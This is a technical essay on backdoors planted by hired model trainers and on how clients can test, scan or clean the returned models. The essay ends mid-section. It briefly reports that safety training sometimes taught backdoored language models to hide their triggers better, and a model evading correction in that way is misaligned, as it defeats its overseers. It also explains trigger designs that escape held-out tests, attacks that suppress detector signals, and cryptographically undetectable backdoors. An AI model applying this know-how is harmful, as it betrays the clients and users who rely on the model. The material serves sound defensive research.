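In the 2023 survey, 71.6% of respondents said that third parties had no access to their training data, and only 4.7% gave third parties access to both the training data and the deployed model's inputs. A data-poisoning attacker needs both to plant a backdoor and then use it, so these figures are another reason to worry less about such attacks. They are much less useful for judging a hired trainer, who already has the data.

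The best-documented case of tampering with a training run happened inside ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, which confirmed in October 2024 that it had dismissed an intern for maliciously interfering with model training. Rogelberg (2024), in *The company that owns TikTok just fired an intern*, reports that social media posts put the damage at up to $10 million. ByteDance called the claims about its losses seriously exaggerated and denied any effect on its commercial projects. It later sued the intern for 8 million yuan, about $1.1 million. According to TechNode's *ByteDance sues former intern for alleged code tampering* (2024), the company alleged that the intern had tampered with a research project in June and July out of dissatisfaction with how resources were allocated. The case involved alleged sabotage, with no sign of a backdoor, but it suggests that one person with ordinary access and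 a grievance can interfere with training even at a company whose reputation is at stake.

Attackers have also targeted published models, but by simpler means. Düzgün (2026), in *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims*, scanned about 3.27 million public model repositories and found five malicious models with 2,428 downloads between them. The main campaign hid a Windows remote-control program after the end of the weights and later changed the template that formats prompts, so that the model would print the command to unpack it. The weights themselves were not malicious. Conventional malware is probably easier for a criminal who wants control of somebody's computer, while a backdoor makes more sense for one who wants to influence the model's decisions.

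The absence of known cases is weaker evidence against the threat than it would be for most crimes. A backdoored model behaves normally under almost all conditions, as Microsoft points out, so a successful attack might never become known. Many users also would not look for one. *Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain* (2026) found that developers often build models with known vulnerabilities into their software without checking where the file came from or whether its hash is correct. Practitioners' accounts also call for some caution, because in interviews for *Industrial practitioners' mental models of adversarial machine learning* (Bieringer, Grosse and colleagues, 2021), practitioners often confused attacks on machine learning with unrelated security threats.

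An honest company can also unknowingly deliver a backdoored model if an employee acts alone or an intruder takes over an employee's account. The tampering may also begin outside the company. Shumailov and colleagues note that code that manipulates the data order could be in the operating system, the storage software or the routine that draws random batches, and that different organisations may control these parts. In the 2023 survey, 88.8% of practitioners used open-source code to develop models. Researchers have described tampered libraries that change the data order or the starting weights, although an attacker would first have to get such a library onto the trainer's machines.

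Clients can rely least on a trainer's reputation when they do not know who is doing the work. A small reseller may have little reputation to lose and may pass the job on to someone else. In an open network like the one behind Covenant-72B, a participant who can leave and return under another name has hardly any reputation to protect. However, such networks still do little training for paying clients.

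For an ordinary client, a lazy trainer is probably more likely to be a problem than a malicious one, because planting a useful backdoor requires a target and some way to profit from the attack.

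## What a good score on held-out data proves

The client can test the model on held-out data with little compute and no cooperation from the trainer. The test supports a precise statistical claim, but only about average accuracy.

### From a score to a guarantee

Suppose the bank draws $n = 10{,}000$ applications at random from those it receives, and the returned classifier gets 94% of them right. Call this measured accuracy $\hat a$. The true accuracy $a$ is the share of all applications of this kind, including future ones, that the classifier would get right. Testing one application is then like tossing a biased coin that comes up "right" with probability $a$. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result from 1963, limits how far the average of $n$ such tosses is likely to fall from $a$:

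$$P(|\hat a - a| \geq t) \leq 2e^{-2nt^2}$$

If the bank wants this probability to be at most 5%, it sets the right-hand side to 0.05 and solves for $t$:

$$t = \sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/0.05)}{2n}} = \sqrt{\frac{3.69}{20{,}000}} \approx 0.0136$$

So the bank can be 95% confident that the true accuracy is within about 1.4 percentage points of the measured one, or between 92.6% and 95.4%. The formula doesn't depend on the model's size or training method, so a classifier with a billion weights needs no more test examples than one with a hundred. Halving the margin takes four times as many examples. With 1,000 examples the margin is 4.3 points, and with a million it is 0.14.

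Hoeffding's inequality gives a conservative margin because it holds for any value of $a$. For a classifier near 94%, an exact calculation gives a margin of about half a percentage point. *Tutorial on Practical Prediction Theory for Classification* (Langford, 2005) recommends that researchers report results with a bound computed from a test set.

The guarantee fails if the test applications differ from the ones the model will process in use, for instance because a recession has changed who applies. It also weakens if the bank reuses the same examples. If the bank tests 100 finished models on its 10,000 applications and keeps the best, the margin that covers all 100 is about 2.0 points. If the trainer sees each score and uses it to build the next model, even that margin fails, because the later models depend on the test data. Dwork, Feldman and colleagues study this problem in *Generalization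 in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (2015). A careful client therefore tells the trainer as little as possible about the score and tests a resubmitted model on fresh examples.

Used this way, the test works well against bad training. Suppose the contract promises a true accuracy of 92%. If the bank requires a measured score of at least 93.2%, a model that falls short of the contract has at most a 5% chance of passing. A model with a true accuracy of 91% has less than one chance in 10,000, while one with a true accuracy of 94% will almost always pass. The test catches such shortfalls whether the trainer was lazy or made an honest mistake, such as mixing up the labels. It does not catch a trainer who charged for the full run but skipped the last third, after accuracy had levelled off, because that model may be as good as the one the bank ordered.

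### Why a trigger escapes the test

If a share $p$ of the bank's ordinary applications contain the trigger by chance, two models that differ only on triggered inputs can differ in accuracy by at most $p$. The trigger would therefore have to appear in more than 1.4% of applications to move the accuracy by more than the 1.4-point margin.

The bank's test set could still contain a triggered application by chance. If each of its $n$ applications independently has the trigger with probability $p$, all of them lack it with probability $(1-p)^n$, so at least one has it with probability $1-(1-p)^n$.

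| Share of ordinary inputs with the trigger | Chance that 10,000 examples include one | Examples needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | more than 99.9% | 3,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 63% | 30,000 |
| 1 in a million | 1% | 3 million |
| 1 in a billion | 0.001% | 3 billion |

Even if a triggered application is in the test set, the bank may not notice it. A classifier with 94% accuracy makes about 600 mistakes on 10,000 applications, so one more wrongly approved loan doesn't stand out.

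The attacker also chooses $p$. If one application in 1,000 is for an amount ending in 37 cents, about ten such applications will be in the test set, and a bank that studied the model's mistakes closely might see a pattern. But the attacker can require a second feature, such as a double space in the applicant's street address. If one application in 1,000 has the double space, and the two features are unrelated, $p$ falls to one in a million. The attacker can still easily put both in an application when needed.

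*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) gives a similar example. A fictional provider, Snoogle, illicitly sells the bank's customers a "profile-cleaning" service that tells them which small details to change to get a loan.

Guessing the trigger is not much more promising than waiting for it. Take a small trigger, a patch of three by three grey pixels, each with 256 possible brightness levels. The number of patterns is

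$$256^9 = 2^{72} \approx 4.7 \times 10^{21}$$

for each position in the image. A computer that tried a billion patterns per second would need about 150,000 years for one position.

Guessing a backdoor's trigger is easier if the trainer was careless, because the backdoor may also respond to similar patterns. If it only matters whether each pixel is bright or dark, a three-by-three patch has $2^9 = 512$ possible patterns, and the client could try them all in every position. But the trainer can add near misses with correct labels to the training data, so that the model learns to ignore them. The client also has no reason to suspect a three-by-three patch. In text, where a model may know 50,000 word fragments, there are about $3 \times 10^{23}$ sequences of five. Some detectors use the weights to calculate which pattern would change the model's answer, but that goes beyond testing the model's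 accuracy.

### Can a better test help?

The simplest improvement is to test on more data, but the table shows how much the bank would need. If a trigger occurs once in a million applications, the bank needs 3 million labelled examples for a 95% chance of including at least one with the trigger. It would then have to distinguish that example from about 180,000 ordinary mistakes.

Training on a test's answers can inflate the score enormously, and keeping the test set secret prevents this. Wu, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks*, trained a small language model on a multiple-choice test after tampering with 5% of the questions, and its score on that test rose from 58.7% to 99.0%. But a trainer who plants a backdoor does not need to see the test set, only to know that the trigger is probably not in it.

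A stress test uses inputs that the client deliberately makes unusual. The bank could take 50 applications that deserve refusal, change the cents in each to every value from 00 to 99, and run the resulting 5,000 inputs through the model. This would expose the simple 37-cent backdoor without any new labels. But somebody at the bank would have to think of varying the cents, and the test would still miss a trigger that also required the double space. Stress tests more reliably find ordinary weaknesses, such as poor accuracy on rare kinds of applicant, and a lazy trainer's model is likely to have some.

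Gu and colleagues suggested that the accuracy threshold could come from a simpler model trained in-house. This is a good check on competence, since a large model that does no better than a small one is probably not worth its price. The client could also inspect the inputs on which the two models disagree. But if the small model is right 90% of the time and the returned one 94%, they must disagree on at least 4% of applications, or 40,000 in a million, and only about one of those would carry the rare trigger.

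The small model may be more useful after the purchase, when the bank can run it alongside the returned model. If somebody uses the backdoor to get approval for an application that plainly deserves refusal, the two models will probably disagree. But the bank would have to review thousands of disagreements by hand, which may cost more than the loans are worth.

A client that had an honest model as good as the returned one could compare the two. *Refereed Learning* (Canetti, Linder and Wagaman, 2025) shows how a client can choose the more accurate of two models, even when they differ on very few inputs, with help from two rival experts, at least one of whom is honest. The client needs random samples from the inputs on which the models disagree, and first has to know how many such inputs there are. One expert states how many are in each half of the set of possible inputs. If a number is wrong,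 the other expert points to that half, and the first expert splits it again. They continue until one input is left, which the client checks itself.

The client has little work to do, but the experts may have a great deal. If the experts know nothing about the two models in advance, the number of inputs they have to query grows exponentially with input length. Canetti and colleagues prove that no general method with this precision can avoid this exponential growth when the experts can only query the models. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues also construct backdoors for which a client who can query both the original model and the backdoored one cannot feasibly find even one input on which they differ.

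Adversarial robustness tests search for small changes to ordinary inputs that flip the model's answer. They can expose a fragile model and might find a backdoor whose trigger is a small change. But honestly trained models have adversarial examples too, so a flipped answer is weak evidence of tampering. A search that finds nothing is also weak evidence that the model is clean, because the trigger may be a kind of change the search did not cover, such as a sticker or an extra sentence.

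### Proving that a model is nearly as good as possible

Even without a backdoor, an acceptance test may also leave the buyer unsure whether a model's accuracy is good for the task. In *Interactive Proofs For Verifying ML*, a lecture at MIT, Shafer (2026) imagines a seller who asks $1 million for a model with 80% accuracy on a validation set. The buyer can check the 80% but may not know whether the data are too noisy for anyone to do better or whether a competent trainer would have reached 95%.

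Goldwasser, Rothblum and colleagues (2020), in *Interactive Proofs for Verifying Machine Learning*, ask whether the trainer can prove to the client that the model is close to the best available. Let $\mathcal H$ be a family of possible models, $\mathcal D$ the distribution of the client's labelled inputs, and $L_{\mathcal D}(h)$ the share of those inputs that model $h$ gets wrong. The client wants a model for which

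$$L_{\mathcal D}(h) \leq L_{\mathcal D}(\mathcal H) + \varepsilon$$

where $L_{\mathcal D}(\mathcal H)$ is the lowest error that any model in the family can achieve and $\varepsilon$ is the shortfall that the client will tolerate. The client and the trainer exchange messages, and the client also draws its own labelled examples. An honest trainer must be able to convince the client with high probability. A dishonest one must almost never get a worse model accepted, however much computing power it has. Goldwasser, Rothblum and colleagues call this PAC verification, after "probably approximately correct" learning, the theory on which it builds.

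If the client knows that some model in the family makes no mistakes, an ordinary acceptance test is enough. For $\varepsilon$ = 10%, the client accepts a model that gets at most 9% of the test examples wrong. By Hoeffding's inequality, about 11,500 examples give at least a 90% chance of accepting a model with a true error of 8% or less, and at least a 90% chance of rejecting one with a true error above 10%. This number does not depend on how complicated the family is, unlike the number of examples needed to learn a good model.

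The client usually doesn't know the lowest possible error, so the trainer has to prove that it is high. Suppose a bank wants a loan rule that approves everyone whose income is above some cutoff. The trainer offers a cutoff that is wrong for 11% of applications and says that no cutoff is wrong for fewer than 10%. As evidence, it identifies two groups that each make up 10% of all applications. People in the first earn less than €20,000 and deserve approval, and people in the second earn more than €60,000 and deserve refusal. A cutoff low enough to approve even one person in the first group approves everyone in the second, and any higher cutoff refuses everyone in the first. Every cutoff is therefore wrong for at least 10% of applications. The bank can estimate the size of both groups from a modest random sample, and it then knows that the offered cutoff's error is within about one percentage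 point of the lowest possible.

To verify a rule that combines $d$ such cutoffs, the client needs a number of examples that grows roughly with $\sqrt d$, while learning the rule from scratch takes a number that grows with $d$. In the original protocol, the accepted model's error could be up to twice the lowest possible error plus $\varepsilon$, but Shafer presents a later version that removes the factor of two. Goldwasser, Rothblum and colleagues also construct a family of rules for which verification saves less, because the client needs as many examples as the trainer, up to a logarithmic factor.

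Later work has added more families. *On the Power of Interactive Proofs for Learning* (Gur, Rajgopal and colleagues, 2024) covers yes-or-no functions that depend on only $k$ of their inputs. The client needs on the order of $2^k$ random examples, regardless of the number of irrelevant inputs. *Testing Distributions Against Bounded Distinguishers* (2026) connects PAC verification with identity testing, in which a tester uses samples to check whether data follow a given distribution. These families are all far simpler than a large neural network, so a client who orders a language model cannot yet ask for such a proof.

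If a trainer could prove its model's quality through PAC verification, the proof would complement a check of the training run. Goldwasser, Rothblum and colleagues note that a trainer can faithfully carry out the promised computation on poor data and deliver a bad model. PAC verification would catch this because it checks the model's quality, not how the trainer produced it.

A good score on held-out data does not rule out a backdoor. Suppose the client counts a model as good if its error is within $\varepsilon$ of the lowest in the family, and a fraction $p$ of inputs contain the trigger. If a trainer takes the best model and changes its answers only on those inputs, its error rises by at most $p$. The altered model therefore still meets the client's definition if $p$ is no larger than $\varepsilon$. With a tolerance of one percentage point and a trigger that occurs once in a million inputs,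 the backdoor uses up at most one ten-thousandth of the tolerance.

The client cannot realistically make $\varepsilon$ smaller than $p$. Shafer shows that, for every family, the number of examples must grow at least in proportion to $\sqrt d/\varepsilon^2$, where $d$ now denotes a standard measure of the family's complexity. If $\varepsilon$ is one in a million, the factor $1/\varepsilon^2$ alone is a trillion.

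### Benchmark scores for language models

Clients who order language models often rely on benchmarks, which are fixed collections of questions or tasks with a scoring rule. The same statistics apply, but the guarantee is usually weaker. A benchmark with 500 questions has a margin of about 6 points under Hoeffding's inequality. The questions are also rarely a random sample of what users will ask, so the score may not estimate the average that the client cares about.

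Wu and colleagues show that a model can gain a backdoor while its benchmark score rises. Their attacker supplies training data that improves the score, with 2% to 10% of the examples poisoned. In the experiments that left the benchmark unchanged, they trained two small language models, Qwen2.5-3B and Gemma 3 4B, for three tasks: answering multiple-choice questions, judging the sentiment of tweets, and answering harmless questions that sound dangerous. Scores rose by 2.28 to 37.26 points, and the backdoors worked on 91.67% to 100% of triggered inputs. In the multiple-choice task, changing how the answer options were labelled triggered the backdoor and made the model choose option A.

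The attacker in these experiments is a data supplier, but a hired trainer could do the same. Despite the gains, the backdoors may have lowered the scores, because Wu and colleagues compared the poisoned models with models without the task-specific training, and training on clean data might have raised the scores further. One of the triggers was fairly easy to find. The sentiment model called any tweet about AI negative, so a client who broke down the results by topic might have noticed.

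A benchmark can also miss behaviour that a model acquired at the start of its training. In *Winter Soldier*, Bouaziz, Usunier and colleagues (2025) trained language models with up to 1.4 billion parameters from scratch and taught them secret responses to secret prompts. They poisoned less than 0.005% of the training text, and the secrets never appeared in it. They found no significant difference between the poisoned and clean models on seven common benchmarks. The researchers wanted to help dataset owners detect unauthorised use of their data, but a malicious trainer could use the same technique.

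Even tampering without a trigger can leave the scores almost unchanged. Su and colleagues picked ten individual predictions to change in each of two models, and altered 100 of the 10,000 training steps for each prediction. All twenty changed. The accuracy of the image classifier, a ResNet, fell from 93.14% to 93.06%. The language model, Qwen3-4B, predicted the next word fragment with accuracy 0.024 percentage points higher than after honest training.

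## Inspecting and cleaning the returned weights

Besides running test examples through the model, a client with the weights can compute how each input value affects the answer, watch individual neurons and compare the file with other models. But it never sees the data the trainer actually used, so it can't use activation clustering or spectral signatures, two well-known ways of finding backdoors.

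Activation clustering and spectral signatures both need the poisoned training set. Gong, Tian and colleagues (2024), in *An Effective and Resilient Backdoor Attack Framework against Deep Neural Networks*, explain that activation clustering records the values in the model's last hidden layer for every training example with a given label. If some examples contain a trigger, their values form a second cluster. Spectral signatures rely on a related statistical analysis. The client could run either method on its own copy of the data, but that copy contains no triggers to detect.

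### Searching for the smallest trigger

*Neural Cleanse* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2019) looks for backdoors using only the model and some correctly labelled examples. Making a digit classifier without a backdoor read every image as a 7 normally takes a large change to the images. If a backdoor makes the classifier read any image with a small white square as a 7, a change no bigger than the square is enough. The client therefore estimates the smallest change that would move all images into each class, and suspects a class that needs a much smaller change than the others.

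For each class $y_t$, the method lays a pattern $\Delta$ over the client's images through a mask $m$. Each mask value lies between 0, which leaves the pixel alone, and 1, which replaces it:

$$x'_{i,j} = (1-m_{i,j})\,x_{i,j} + m_{i,j}\,\Delta_{i,j}$$

The computer then adjusts $m$ and $\Delta$ step by step to minimise, over the clean images,

$$\ell\big(y_t, F_\Theta(x')\big) + \lambda \sum_{i,j} m_{i,j}$$

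The first term is small when the model outputs $y_t$, and the sum measures the size of the mask. Wang and colleagues tune the weight $\lambda$ during the search so that the pattern still makes the model output $y_t$ for more than 99% of the images. Repeating the search for every class gives one mask size per class.

Suppose the ten digits give mask sizes of 12, 60, 64, 66, 70, 72, 75, 78, 80 and 85 (invented figures). The median is 71. The median distance from 71 is 7, which is called the median absolute deviation. Multiplying it by 1.4826 makes it comparable to a standard deviation, here about 10.4. The class with size 12 is 59 below the median, so its anomaly index is 59/10.4, or 5.7. The method flags any class whose mask is smaller than the median and whose index is above 2. The next smallest mask, at 60, has an index of 1.1, so its class is not flagged.

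Wang and colleagues tested six backdoored image classifiers and their clean counterparts. The method's index was above 3 for every backdoored model and below 2 for every clean one. In four of the six backdoored models, the method flagged only the attacker's target class. In a face recogniser with 1,283 classes, it also flagged 23 classes the attacker had not targeted. Checking that model took 5.2 hours on one graphics card, or 1.3 hours with a shortcut that drops unpromising classes early. A full search on the most complex models could take 17 days.

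The outlier test could never flag the bank's classifier, even if the bank adapted the search from pixels to loan applications. The classifier has only two classes, "approve" and "refuse", so both mask sizes lie equally far from the median and the index is always 1/1.4826, or 0.67. The bank would have to compare the mask sizes with those of honestly trained models instead.

The method also assumes that the trigger is small, that it works on almost any input and that most classes have no backdoor. Some newer attacks change the whole image instead of adding a small patch. WaNet slightly warps it, for example, and BppAttack reduces its range of colours. The evasion that Jia and colleagues tested could make Neural Cleanse miss about half of the backdoored models, even with the simple patches it was designed to find.

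### Learning from other backdoored models

Another approach is to train many models, some clean and some with different backdoors, and then train a classifier to tell the two groups apart. MNTD, the best-known method of this kind, uses a "meta-classifier" that classifies a model by its outputs on a set of test inputs. *Universal Litmus Patterns* (Kolouri, Saha and colleagues, 2020) similarly feeds a network fixed patterns that reveal whether it has a backdoor. Other methods classify models directly from their weights.

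A client who had to pay someone to train one model would struggle to train hundreds. This is less of a problem for the small sets of added weights that LoRA fine-tuning produces. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026) cites a detector of this kind whose developers calibrated it on 400 clean and 100 poisoned sets for each base model. Such detectors can separate the two groups perfectly, but Khilar also cites a study in which performance fell sharply on larger models. The ROC-AUC, which is the chance that a detector rates a random backdoored model as more suspicious than a random clean one, was 1.00 for models with 1.5 billion parameters and 0.65 for models with 7 billion. Guessing would give 0.5.

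The largest test of these ideas was TrojAI, a programme started in 2020 by IARPA, the US intelligence agencies' research arm. Research teams built detectors, and the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) helped run them on hidden collections of clean and backdoored models. The tests covered image classifiers, language models, game-playing agents and malware detectors. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), the programme's final report, concludes that weight analysis is fast and works best on small models when reference models are available. Searching for the trigger takes more computation but was arguably the most successful approach, especially as models grew.

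The detectors often overfitted to the models they were trained on. Many worked well on a new architecture or dataset but were extremely sensitive to changes in the learning rate, training length and trigger type. A hired trainer controls all of these, so the detector's builder would have to guess the trainer's choices, and the trainer may know those guesses.

In a 2024 round on language models, every planted trigger worked more than 95% of the time, and the best detector from each of four teams scored a perfect 1.0. When the evaluators ran these detectors on 12 models whose triggers worked less often, the results varied widely, and the worst detector did little better than guessing. Twelve models is a small sample, and in an earlier round on question answering, weaker backdoors lowered the typical score by less than 0.05. Still, a trainer may not need a reliable backdoor, because someone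 whose trigger fails half the time can submit a second loan application.

Inspection can raise false alarms because clean models also learn shortcuts, such as associating cows with grass. An attacker may be able to exploit these shortcuts, which Reese and colleagues call "natural trojans", much like planted triggers. A client who finds one learns something useful about the model, but can't conclude that the trainer cheated.

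A person may also fail to recognise a trigger that a search has recovered. In a 2024 competition, teams tried to recover 16 triggers from one image classifier, and 100 survey participants tried to identify each trigger from eight options using the results. With the TrojAI evaluators' method, which came second, 92% recognised a clownfish sticker, but only 5% recognised a wood-grain texture applied to the whole image, below the 12.5% expected from guessing.

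### Scanning language models

Neural Cleanse can adjust a pixel a little at a time, but words can't be changed gradually. A language model also has no short list of classes to check one by one. In one public challenge that Khilar cites, gradient-based trigger searches reached a recall of about 16%, comparable to sampling sentences at random. More recent scanners narrow the search first.

*The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026), a Microsoft study, describes a scanner that extracts poisoned training examples from the model itself. Language models memorise some of their training text, and the researchers found that backdoored models often memorise the poisoned examples especially well. The scanner prompts the model with only the formatting that normally comes just before a user's message, generates 510 continuations with different sampling settings, and collects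 fragments that recur among them.

The scanner puts each fragment in front of a few ordinary questions and measures three signs of a real trigger. First, the rest of the prompt draws little on the trigger words, as measured by the model's attention weights. Second, the model's output becomes more predictable. Third, the output differs from the answer the model would give without the trigger. The scanner keeps the ten best candidates and checks whether any of them clearly changes the model's behaviour.

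The researchers tested the scanner on 47 backdoored models with 270 million to 14 billion parameters, 45 of which they had poisoned themselves. It caught 36 of 41 models that repeated a fixed hateful sentence and five of six that wrote insecure code. It raised no false alarms on 13 clean models, but with so few models, the true false-alarm rate could be as high as about 21% (at 95% confidence). The scanner beat two recent competitors, BAIT and ICLScan, on every group of models where the researchers had results for both. BAIT works only for backdoors with a fixed output, and ICLScan requires its user to know what the backdoor does.

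These are good results, but all 41 models had the same trigger and the same hateful sentence, so the test covers very few backdoors. The last step also needs a way to score misbehaviour. Bullwinkel and colleagues wrote one score for fixed outputs and another for insecure code, and a client worried about slanted loan decisions would need a third. The scanner also depends on the model having memorised poisoned examples. If a trainer edited the finished weights by hand, without using poisoned text, the model would presumably have no such examples to leak.

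The scanner doesn't have to find the exact trigger. In the smallest model, a single fragment of the five-part trigger set off the backdoor about half the time. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) also reports that words other than the planted trigger can produce the harmful response. But as Bullwinkel and colleagues acknowledge, a trainer can train the model to ignore inexact triggers.

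A trigger can also be a meaning with no fixed wording. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) describes a backdoor that responds to obsessive enthusiasm for a fictional franchise, in this case Harry Potter. The researchers had the model write 512 short texts without a prompt, and only one was related to the backdoor. They tested the premise that backdoored models leak their triggers and did not run the whole scanner, but a scanner that looks for recurring fragments would have had little relevant text to search.

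Khilar's method works without running the suspect model. It subtracts the original open model's weights from the fine-tuned ones and ranks the word fragments in the vocabulary by how strongly the difference in the early layers acts on them. This ranking alone is almost useless, because any two fine-tuned versions of a model tend to amplify the same fragments. The client therefore also needs about five clean fine-tuned versions, which can be for other tasks, to find the fragments that stand out only in the suspect. For a backdoor with the trigger "Quartz ledger:", the method ranked "ledger" first among 49,152 fragments.

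This method suits a client who orders fine-tuning of a known open model and can afford a few small runs. The top-ranked fragment belonged to the trigger in all 14 ordinary backdoors, but the two models tested had well under a billion parameters. Khilar also built an attack that suppresses the measured signal during training. The method failed every time against this attack, while the backdoor still worked perfectly and clean accuracy did not change.

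Clients who can only send prompts have even less information. *An Empirical Study of Output-to-Input Loops for Black-Box Backdoor Detection* (2026) tests feeding a model's answers back to it as new prompts. Across six fine-tuned models, this method found a trigger in 2.16% of rounds, compared with 0.83% for repeating the same prompt. In one model, neither method found a trigger.

### Removing a backdoor without finding it

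A client can also try to disable a backdoor without first establishing whether there is one. *Fine-Pruning* (Liu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2018) describes a method for a client who has outsourced training to a dishonest trainer. It targets the trigger-detecting neurons that Gu and colleagues had found, which are almost inactive on ordinary inputs. The client runs its clean examples through the network, records the average activity of each neuron in the last layer of image filters, and removes the least active neurons one by one until accuracy starts to fall. It then trains the remaining network a little further on clean data.

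Neither pruning nor further training is enough alone. Further training on clean examples hardly changes the neurons that stay silent on those examples, because they receive almost no gradient. Pruning removes the silent neurons, but an attacker who expects it can make the backdoor share neurons with the ordinary task. When Liu and colleagues pruned a face recogniser that they had backdoored in this way, its accuracy on clean inputs fell below 23% before the backdoor stopped working. Further training can change the shared neurons, though, because clean examples activate them.

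| Attack success rate | No defence | Further training only | Fine-Pruning | Fine-Pruning, attacker expects pruning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Face recognition | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Speech recognition | 77% | 44% | 2% | 0% |
| Traffic signs (any wrong answer counts) | 99% | 92% | 29% | 37% |

Accuracy on clean inputs fell by at most 0.2 percentage points and rose for the traffic signs. The extra training took minutes, whereas training one of these networks from scratch could take days. Wang and colleagues later found, however, that Fine-Pruning quickly reduced the accuracy of one of their own traffic-sign networks. *Adversarial Neuron Pruning Purifies Backdoored Deep Models* proposes a different way to choose which neurons to prune. The method deliberately disturbs neurons, because backdoored networks then tend to give the attacker's answer even on clean inputs.

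Liu and colleagues say they cannot guarantee that their defense will remove a backdoor. The trainer chooses the weights from which the client's further training starts, and may be able to choose weights that keep the backdoor intact through that training.

Cleaning is harder still with language models. Reese and colleagues note that in the Anthropic experiments where safety training failed to remove a backdoor, provoking bad behaviour and training the models to avoid it sometimes only taught them to recognise their triggers more precisely, which hid the backdoor better. Locating a trigger also doesn't reveal which weights to repair. When Khilar reset every weight that the method reads to its original value, the backdoor still worked 97% of the time. After several years of TrojAI, Reese and colleagues say that removing a backdoor completely without damaging the model is still an unsolved problem.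 Cryptographers have proved that some backdoors can't be detected even with full access to the weights, but that repair can still work in certain settings.

In 2018 a client could clean an image classifier in minutes on a graphics card. But a client who outsourced the training of a 70-billion-parameter language model for lack of suitable chips would probably have to hire a second trainer to clean it, and would then need to check that trainer's work too.

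## What cryptography proves about hiding and removing backdoors

Each detector in the previous section looks for a particular sign of a backdoor, and a trainer who knows the sign can try to suppress it. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues proved in 2022 that a trainer can plant an undetectable backdoor in some kinds of model. Detecting it in a feasible amount of time, even with access to every weight, would mean also solving a problem that cryptographers believe to be intractable. The proofs cover fewer models than this may suggest, and a client may be able to remove a backdoor without detecting it.

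### What "undetectable" means

The definition starts from an honest training algorithm, Train, which produces a classifier $h$ that answers +1 or −1, say "approve" or "refuse". A backdoor is a pair of algorithms called Backdoor and Activate. Backdoor trains a classifier $\tilde h$ for the client and also outputs a secret key. Activate takes the key and an input $x$ and computes an altered input $x'$ with

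$$\tilde h(x') = -\tilde h(x) \quad\text{and}\quad \lVert x'-x\rVert \leq r$$

where $r$ limits how far the input may move. Snoogle would run Backdoor once, to make the bank's classifier, and Activate once for every customer who pays. Unlike the fixed 37-cent ending, the alteration may differ from one application to the next.

Now give a detector $A$ one model, either honest or backdoored, and let it output 1 if it judges the model to be backdoored. The backdoor is undetectable if, for every detector that runs in polynomial time,

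$$\big|\Pr[A(h)=1]-\Pr[A(\tilde h)=1]\big| \leq \mathrm{negl}(n)$$

Here $n$ is a security parameter, which the trainer can raise by using longer keys, and $\mathrm{negl}(n)$ shrinks faster than $1/n^c$ for any fixed $c$. A detector that flags 30% of honest models would also flag almost exactly 30% of backdoored ones, so its results would not help the client tell the two apart.

Black-box undetectability means the condition holds for detectors that can only send inputs and read the outputs. White-box undetectability is much stronger, because the detector also receives the architecture and every weight. Either kind implies the backdoored model is about as accurate as an honest one, since otherwise a test on held-out data would tell them apart.

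The definition compares the backdoored model with the output of one honest training algorithm. A proof for one training algorithm therefore doesn't carry over to another, which is the main limit on the results.

Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues also define non-replicability, which concerns copying a backdoor rather than detecting it. Suppose an outsider has the backdoored model and can ask Snoogle to alter as many applications as they like. The backdoor is non-replicable if these altered applications give the outsider practically no help in altering a new one. The definition compares the outsider's success with and without this help because the model may have ordinary adversarial examples that anyone could find. Snoogle would want non-replicability because a customer could otherwise start a rival service.

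### A signature check beside the classifier

A simple version of the first construction uses a checksum. The trainer divides the numbers in the input into $n$ groups and secretly assigns "odd" or "even" to each group. An input matches this pattern if the count of non-negative numbers in every group is odd or even as assigned. The trainer then adds a small circuit that overrides the model's output whenever an input matches. With 100 groups, a given input matches a random pattern with probability $2^{-100}$, or about one in $10^{30}$. But anyone who knows the pattern can make any input match by flipping the sign of at most one number per group. One more number determines which answer the circuit gives.

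The pattern is written into the network, and anyone who finds it there or works it out from enough altered inputs can use the backdoor.

A digital signature solves this problem. The signer has a secret key for signing messages and publishes a second key with which anyone can check a signature but nobody can make one. Suppose the input consists of some content $c$, one bit $y$ for the answer that the attacker wants, and a stretch of $n$ bits $q$ with room for a signature. The backdoored model computes

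$$\tilde h(c,y,q)=\begin{cases}(-1)^y & \text{if } q \text{ is a valid signature of } (c,y)\\ h(c,y,q) & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

The model contains only the public key for checking signatures. To get a loan approved, Snoogle signs the application with the secret key and writes the signature into details that nobody looks at closely, which changes at most $n+1$ bits. An image has enough room for this, but a loan application with a few dozen fields may not.

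The two models differ only on inputs that contain a valid signature. Finding such an input without the secret key would mean forging a signature, which is infeasible even for someone who has read all the weights of $\tilde h$. The backdoor is also non-replicable, because a signature on one application is not valid for another. The proof works for any original model and assumes only that there are one-way functions, which are easy to compute but hard to reverse. Most modern cryptography already depends on that assumption.

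But this backdoor is only black-box undetectable. The checking circuit is extra structure, and Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues accept that someone who reads the weights may recognise it. They show that the check for some signature schemes fits into four layers of a neural network, so a deeper network would need no additional layers, but they don't prove that the result would look natural. A client who had fixed the architecture, as in BadNets, would force the trainer to fit the circuit into the specified layers. A client who recognised the circuit could remove it without seeing a valid signature.

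### Tampering only with the random numbers

The white-box result concerns a method called random Fourier features, which Rahimi and Recht introduced in 2007. It produces a network with one hidden layer:

$$h(x)=\mathrm{sgn}\left(\sum_{i=1}^{m} w_i\cos\big(2\pi(\langle g_i,x\rangle+b_i)\big)\right)$$

Each $g_i$ is a list of $d$ random numbers from the standard normal distribution, where $d$ is the length of the input $x$, and $\langle g_i,x\rangle$ is the sum of the products of matching entries. Each $b_i$ is a random number between 0 and 1. The computer draws these numbers once, then trains only the output weights $w_i$.

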